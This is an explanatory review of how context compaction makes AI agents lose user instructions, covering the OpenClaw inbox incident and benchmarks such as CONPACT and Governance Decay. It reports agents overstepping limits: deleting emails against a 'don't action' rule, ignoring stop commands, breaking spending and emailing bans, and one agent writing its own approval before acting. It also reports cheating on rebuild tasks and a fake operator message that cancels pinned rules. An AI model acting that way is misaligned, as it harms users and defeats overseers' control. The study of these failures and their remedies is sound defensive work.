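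An agent's conversation grows with every reply and tool result. Once it passes a threshold, often 90 to 95% of the context window, the program running the agent asks the model to summarise the conversation, then replaces the conversation with the summary. The next summary is made from this one and any text that follows it, so a fact left out of one summary will be missing from later ones unless the user repeats it or the agent finds it again.

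The program usually keeps the full history on disk, so it could write a new summary from the original text before each query. Agents don't do this because it would be slow and expensive. Tirmazi and colleagues report that condensing 800,000 tokens (words or parts of words) into 100,000 with the model Claude Fable 5 would cost $13 and take at least 26 minutes.

### What a summary of limited size can hold

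Tirmazi and colleagues model a single compaction as a game. The agent's history is a set 𝒳 of items, such as error messages, design decisions and instructions. In the *selection game*, the compactor keeps some of the items, up to a total size B. In the *generation game*, it may write any message of length up to B. A query q then arrives, and the agent must answer it from what is left. If Cond is the rule for writing the message and Int is the rule for reading it, the agent's answer is

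$$\hat a=\mathrm{Int}\big(\mathrm{Cond}(\mathcal X),\,q\big)$$

and its score is a number between 0 and 1. The compactor has to commit to its message before it sees the query. It may know how likely each query is, or it may face an opponent who picks the worst one without seeing the message.

The generation game is equivalent to a standard problem in computer science, *one-way communication*. Alice knows 𝒳 and sends Bob one message, which he must use to answer q. Any pair of rules that works for Alice and Bob also works for the writer and reader of a summary, so the shortest sufficient message is the same in both. Known limits on how short the message can be therefore apply to summaries. For example, an agent might record which software packages a project uses and later have to say whether any of them appears on a list of vulnerable packages. If the list could contain any packages, a summary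 that always lets the agent answer correctly can't be much shorter than the record.

Writing a new message can take less space than selecting existing items to keep. Suppose a system has 1,024 settings, each with a 10-bit name, and the agent must remember exactly which ones are on. A written message needs 1,024 bits, one per setting. A selection of names needs up to 10,240 bits. Changing which selection represents which combination of settings can't lower that maximum, because there are only as many selections as combinations, so one combination must be represented by keeping every name.

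These results concern how much information fits, not whether a language model can find a good way to encode it. Tirmazi and colleagues tested whether one can, using 15,000 web addresses and Anthropic's compaction service running Claude Opus 4.8. They told the service that it would only need to say whether a given address was on the list. With the full list in context, the model was wrong 2% of the time. After compaction it was wrong 51 to 56% of the time, no better than guessing. The summaries, of about 14,000 bits, mostly described what kinds of addresses the list contained. A Bloom filter of that size, a standard data structure for such lists, would have been wrong about a third of the time, and the theoretical minimum error rate at that size is about 26%.

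Thousands of arbitrary strings are unusually hard to summarise. A standing instruction, however, takes up a few dozen tokens at most, so it easily fits in a summary of several hundred. If it disappears, the cause is how the summariser selects content rather than a lack of space.

### An inbox and three kinds of failure

In February 2026 Summer Yue, a director of alignment research at Meta, let OpenClaw, an open-source agent, work on her email. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenClaw wipes inbox of Meta AI alignment director*, she asked it to suggest what to archive or delete, and added "don't action until I tell you to". It began deleting messages anyway. She twice told it to stop, then ran to her computer to end the process. Ahmed (2026), in *The world's largest tech gathering is talking about 'accountability laundering'*, quotes Yue's post about the episode and reports that she had first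 tried the agent on a small test inbox. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1542* reports that she attributed the deletions to the agent losing her instruction during compaction.

Compaction could have removed the original instruction, but it doesn't obviously explain why the agent carried on after it received new instructions to stop.

An agent can break a rule after compaction in three ways. The rule may be *missing from the summary*, so that histories with and without the rule lead to the same agent state. This is the only one of the three failures that a better summary would prevent. The rule may also be *present but not followed*, in which case the memory is adequate and the fault is in the policy. Or the agent may *plan differently from the same information*, because the summary preserves the facts but doesn't determine which of several courses to take.

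Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, built an experiment around Yue's case. They gave an agent running on gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, an inbox of 460 emails and asked it to suggest deletions but not to act until told. The inbox held about 157,000 tokens, and compaction took place at 100,000. They used OpenClaw's summarising prompt, which has a section for the user's constraints. After compaction, a script told the agent to continue, in one of five wordings, but never authorised a deletion.

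No session contained a deletion before compaction, but 30 of 100 did afterwards. When the experimenters repeated the rule in the first message after compaction, the number of sessions with a deletion was 13.

The rule was missing from the summary in 75 of the 100 sessions, and the agent deleted emails in 28 of those (37%). When the summary kept the rule, the agent deleted emails in 2 of 25 sessions (8%). This suggests that most of the deletions happened because the rule was gone. However, Wang and colleagues produced the 100 sessions by continuing each of only 20 summaries five times, so the evidence is weaker than 100 independent sessions would provide. They also had no comparison group that continued without compaction, so some of the rise from zero could reflect the later stage of the task.

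### Which instructions survive

Wang and colleagues also measured how often rules in general survive summarisation. Their benchmark, CONPACT, inserts one of 15 rules into a long history, has a summariser compact the history, and asks another model whether the rule is still in the result. The rules include "Don't send any messages or emails on my behalf" and a request for metric units. The histories come from tool-using agents, research agents and ordinary chats. The rule is in the user's first message unless the experiment varies its position.

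On average, 17% of the rules survived, but the rate depended heavily on the summariser and the type of history.

| Method | Tool use | Research | Chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| keep only the last five turns | 0.4% | 0% | 0% |
| gpt-oss-120b, general prompt | 18.5% | 8.4% | 1.3% |
| gpt-oss-120b, prompt with a section for constraints | 36.3% | 19.6% | 0% |
| GPT-5.4-mini, general prompt | 53.7% | 26.0% | 28.3% |
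| GPT-5.4-mini, prompt with a section for constraints | 88.4% | 98.0% | 6.7% |

The GPT-5.4-mini rows come from histories of 220,000 tokens and the others from histories of 100,000. The chat histories were especially difficult, perhaps because each one joins about 128 separate conversations. A summariser could reasonably treat a rule from the first conversation as no longer applying.

Rules survived compaction much more often when the history was short or the rule appeared late in it. With histories of only 10,000 tokens, survival reached about 90% in the tool-use setting. With 100,000 tokens and the better gpt-oss prompt, 36% of rules survived from the first user message, 57% from the middle and 80% from the last message before compaction. In one comparison, calling the rule an important constraint raised survival from 24% to 38%. Repeating the rule also raised survival, mostly over the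 first ten repetitions.

Other researchers found much higher survival in real coding sessions. Salle, Bhatnagar and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Compaction-Friendly*, took 44 sessions between users and a coding agent and identified 269 constraints that still applied when compaction occurred. The next summary preserved 81% of them. The losses were uneven:

| Type of instruction | Share lost |
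|---|---|
| what to build | 6.2% |
| how to go about the work | 35.9% |
| what not to do or touch | 36.8% |

The 17% and the 81% measure different things. Salle and colleagues counted a constraint as preserved if the summary clearly implied it, while Wang and colleagues required the summary to state it as an instruction. Many of the constraints in the coding sessions also described the product, which a summary of the work would naturally mention. When Wang and colleagues looked at 126 rules that people had written into real software requests, no summariser kept more than 28.6%. Neither study gives a rate that applies to all agents, but both found that summaries often omit instructions about how to work.

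### What agents do without the rule

A missing rule does harm only if the agent would otherwise have followed it. *Governance Decay* (Chen, 2026) tested this with seven models from different developers and nine tasks. Five tasks involve rules that an organisation might set, such as a ban on emailing outsiders or a $100 spending limit. The other four involve actions that models often refuse anyway, such as disclosing a customer's social security number. In each episode the agent receives the rule, completes some harmless steps and then gets a request that would break the rule. A program checks the agent's tool call for the forbidden effect.

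The main run has 1,323 episodes, with 189 in each of seven conditions. No model broke the rule when it was in full view. After one compaction, models broke it in 30% of episodes, compared with 47% when they had never received a rule. The rate after compaction ranged from 0% for GLM-5.1 to 59% for DeepSeek-V4-Flash and Kimi-K2.5. Compaction raised the violation rate by 50 percentage points for the organisational rules but by only 6 for the actions that models tend to refuse anyway.

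Chen had three models judge whether the summary still contained the rule in 81 of the compaction episodes. The agent broke the rule in none of the 18 episodes where a majority judged it present, and in 40% of the 63 where it was missing. A smaller test with GLM-5.1 gives more direct evidence that losing the rule causes violations. The agent never broke the rule when it was visible in an uncompressed history of 5,900 tokens. It broke the rule 60% of the time when Chen removed it from the summary, and never when Chen put it back.

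Chen also had one model write the summary and another act on it, with 15 episodes for each pairing:

| Summary written by | DeepSeek acts | GLM acts | Claude acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 93% | 53% | 33% |
| GLM | 13% | 7% | 7% |
| Claude | 60% | 53% | 47% |

GLM's good record in the main run therefore came largely from its summaries. Chen concludes that the summariser, not the agent, causes the failure. The top row doesn't fully support this, because violations with DeepSeek's summaries ranged from 33% to 93% depending on which model acted. Some models are evidently more cautious than others when they can't see a rule.

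Chen deliberately kept the summaries short, so the violation rates may be higher than in ordinary use. When the summary limit fell from 300 words to 15, the share of rules that survived fell from 88% to 23%, and the violation rate rose from 7% to 28%. In another test, four rounds of compaction raised the violation rate from 0% to 78%.

### Why task scores barely change

Developers who judge compaction by agents' task scores may not notice any of this. Salle and colleagues ran four models on long tasks, such as reproducing research papers and rebuilding programs from scratch, and varied how early compaction began. Starting at 160,000 tokens instead of 380,000 caused many more compactions, about 15 per run instead of 2 for GPT-5.4. Scores stayed about the same for GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6. With early compaction, GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model, scored 0.38 instead of about 0.60 on reproducing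 research papers. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview rarely filled enough context to trigger compaction.

The program-rebuilding tasks came with three rules against cheating: no copying of the original program, no internet access, and no implementation derived from the original. Although the summarising prompt included an instruction to record constraints that should persist, the first summary in a run omitted an average of 0.9 of the three rules, and the tenth omitted 1.9. Claude Opus 4.6 omitted an average of 0.5 rules per summary, and GPT-5.3-Codex omitted 2.7. Part of the increase over a run may arise because the models that summarise most often, and so supply more of the later summaries, also omit the most rules.

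Salle and colleagues attribute the steady scores to what the agent can recover after compaction. Its code, data and results stay on disk, so it can reread them. The task's goal is fixed, and the agent can infer it fairly easily from the work in progress. A rule such as "no internet access" exists only in the conversation, so if compaction drops it, the agent would find no sign in the files that it is missing. The loss wouldn't show up in the score either, because the score measures the finished work.

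The agents that cheated in these runs had started before the first compaction, so the runs don't show that losing the rules causes cheating. Salle and colleagues suggest that cheating may instead lead agents to leave rules out of their summaries, since an agent already breaking a rule has little reason to include it.

### Rules in view that agents do not follow

An agent can neglect an instruction even without compaction, and much of what looks like forgetting is a failure to act on text that the model can still read. In CONPACT, a model with the whole 100,000-token history, including the rule, chose the compliant one of two answers 59 to 71% of the time, compared with 46 to 51% without the rule. When the rule was placed between a compacted history and the question, the model chose the compliant answer at least 94% of the time. In a version with six of the rules, where the model wrote its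 own reply or tool call, it complied 73% of the time with the rule somewhere in the full history, 32% after compaction and nearly 100% with the rule at the end.

Researchers have also studied *goal drift*, in which an agent gradually departs from the goal in its instructions. *Technical Report* (2025) evaluates goal drift in language-model agents over contexts of more than 100,000 tokens. It compares each agent's behaviour with a neutral baseline when the environment offers competing goals, or after the agent has pursued another goal as a means to its own. All the agents drifted to some degree, and they drifted more when the task required them to adapt over a long period and when the environment pushed them away from their goal.

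Newer models are better at keeping to their assigned goals under pressure. In *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026), recent agents told to maximise profit for a simulated hedge fund mostly did so, even when the experimenters tried to divert them. But when they continued from the history of a weaker agent that had already drifted, they often drifted in the same direction. A model's general tendency to prioritise higher-ranking instructions was a poor predictor of how well it resisted drift.

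The agent also inherits the summary as its history. In Wang and colleagues' example session, the summary omitted the instruction to wait and described the task as deleting promotional and spam emails. An agent that starts from such a summary may treat deletion as already decided, even if the user then repeats the rule. This could explain some of the 13 sessions in which the agent deleted emails after a reminder, although the experiment didn't test it. In one, the agent wrote something resembling the user's approval and then acted on it. In another, it asked for confirmation and called the deletion tool at the same time.

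The inbox experiment also gives some evidence of the third kind of failure, in which an agent plans differently from the same information. Fifteen summaries omitted the rule, and the experimenters continued each of them five times. The agent deleted emails in 28 of these 75 sessions. Since 28 is not a multiple of five, at least one summary led to deletions in some continuations but not in others. The continuations differed only in the wording of a message such as "Go on" and in the randomness of the model's replies.

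This variation matters even when every plan is acceptable. Suppose an agent is renaming files and could put the date either first or last. Its summary records that it should make the names consistent, but not which order it chose. In a new call, the agent may pick the other order and leave half the folder in each style. To prevent this, the summary needs to record the decision as well as the facts behind it. OpenClaw's summarising prompt has a section for key decisions, but none of these studies measured how often agents switch plans when the decision is missing from the summary.

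### Keeping rules outside the summary

The simplest remedy is to ask the summariser to keep the rules. Wang and colleagues tested this on the chat histories by adding a sentence to the summariser's prompt that asked for every constraint that should continue to apply. The share of rules that survived rose from 1.3% to 24.8% with gpt-oss-120b and from 3.3% to 37.6% with another open-weight model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, so most of the rules were still lost.

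A better approach, which Chen calls *constraint pinning*, is for the agent's program to store each rule outside the text being summarised and add it back word for word after every compaction. With pinning, violations fell to zero for all seven models. The pinned text averaged about 47 tokens. Pinning also did not make the agents too cautious. In a test with permitted actions, such as emailing a colleague inside the company, they completed 99% with pinning and 90% with the rule in an ordinary full history.

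Someone must identify a rule before it can be pinned. Wang and colleagues automated this step with a small language model that reads each user message and adds any lasting instruction to a list, which the program then places after the summary. The list captured 90 to 95% of the rules, depending on the type of history. Compliance on the two-choice questions rose from about 54% to between 93% and 96%. Rules about actions, which forbid things like sending or deleting, were the hardest to capture, at 88% on average.

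The high compliance figures may not carry over to long tasks. In CONPACT, one question immediately follows the rule, whereas the agent in the inbox experiment kept working through hundreds of emails after its reminder. Its 13 failures in 100 sessions are probably a better guide to how well a single restatement works in a long task with an inaccurate summary.

Pinned rules can also become out of date. Users change their minds, so the program must be able to remove rules as well as add them, and to tell who is asking. Chen tested a fake operator message, placed in the recent conversation, that purported to cancel the pinned rules. It led to violations in 17% of episodes, and in 10% after Chen labelled the pinned rules as impossible to override from the conversation. A model can't reliably recognise its operator from text alone, so Chen argues that rule changes should arrive through a separate,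 trusted channel.

Rules in the system prompt usually survive compaction, because many programs leave that prompt unchanged. In Chen's tests, a rule placed there lost none of its effect after compaction, but violations rose by 50 points when the same rule was in a user message. Keeping the earliest part of the conversation also worked in Chen's tasks, where the rule came at the start, but it would not protect a rule that the user adds later.

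Keeping a full record on disk does not reliably help. Salle and colleagues saved the entire history to a file before each compaction and gave its location in the summary. Task scores did not improve, and GPT-5.3-Codex's scores on the research papers fell from 0.38 to about 0.24. An agent that doesn't know it has forgotten an instruction also has little reason to look for it. Notes are more likely to help if the program loads them after every compaction than if the agent has to decide to open them.

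### Acting when a rule may be missing

No summariser or list is perfect, so an agent also needs a sensible way to act when its memory doesn't settle the matter. Suppose that users forbid deletion in 20% of tasks, and that after compaction the agent can't tell whether this is one of them. Deleting is worth 1 if the user allows it and −10 if not. Asking first is worth 0.5 in either case. The expected payoff of deleting is

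$$0.8\times 1+0.2\times(-10)=-1.2$$

so the best rule for this memory state is to ask. Deleting would be better only if the probability of a ban were below 1/22, or about 4.5%. An agent that deletes whenever it sees no ban is acting as if it were at least that sure.

The designer's approach gives this answer because it chooses one action for all histories that lead to the same memory. Before compaction, an agent that has just read that deletion is allowed might disagree, since it would prefer its later self to delete, for a payoff of 1 instead of 0.5. Such conflicts are to be expected because the two histories differ in what the user wrote, not in what the agent did, so the agent's memory lacks A-loss recall. The agent can resolve the conflict by writing "the user allows deletion" into the summary. If the note is fully reliable, the average payoff rises from 0.5 to 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.9.

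Real notes are not fully reliable, and it then matters what they record. Suppose the summary records only bans, and a ban survives with probability r. If the summary contains no ban, the probability that there was one is

$$\frac{0.2\,(1-r)}{0.2\,(1-r)+0.8}$$

For r = 17%, the average in CONPACT, this is 17.2%, so the agent should still ask every time. Once r exceeds about 81%, the absence of a ban is strong enough evidence for the agent to delete without asking. At 93%, roughly what the separate list of rules achieved, the agent would delete against the user's wishes in 1.4% of all tasks.

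The alternative is to record permissions, and to ask whenever the summary contains none. A lost note then leads to an unnecessary question instead of a forbidden deletion. If the summary never invents a ban or a permission, the average payoffs under the best policy are as follows:

| Probability that a note survives | Summary records bans | Summary records permissions |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.50 | 0.50 |
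| 17% | 0.50 | 0.57 |
| 93% | 0.75 | 0.87 |
| 100% | 0.90 | 0.90 |

A developer could use the system prompt to tell the agent to ask before deleting anything unless the user's permission is on record. This can fail if the agent writes the approval itself, as one did in the inbox experiment. Wang and colleagues let deletion calls go through without a separate check. A program could instead hold each deletion until the user confirms it, which would not depend on what the model remembered.
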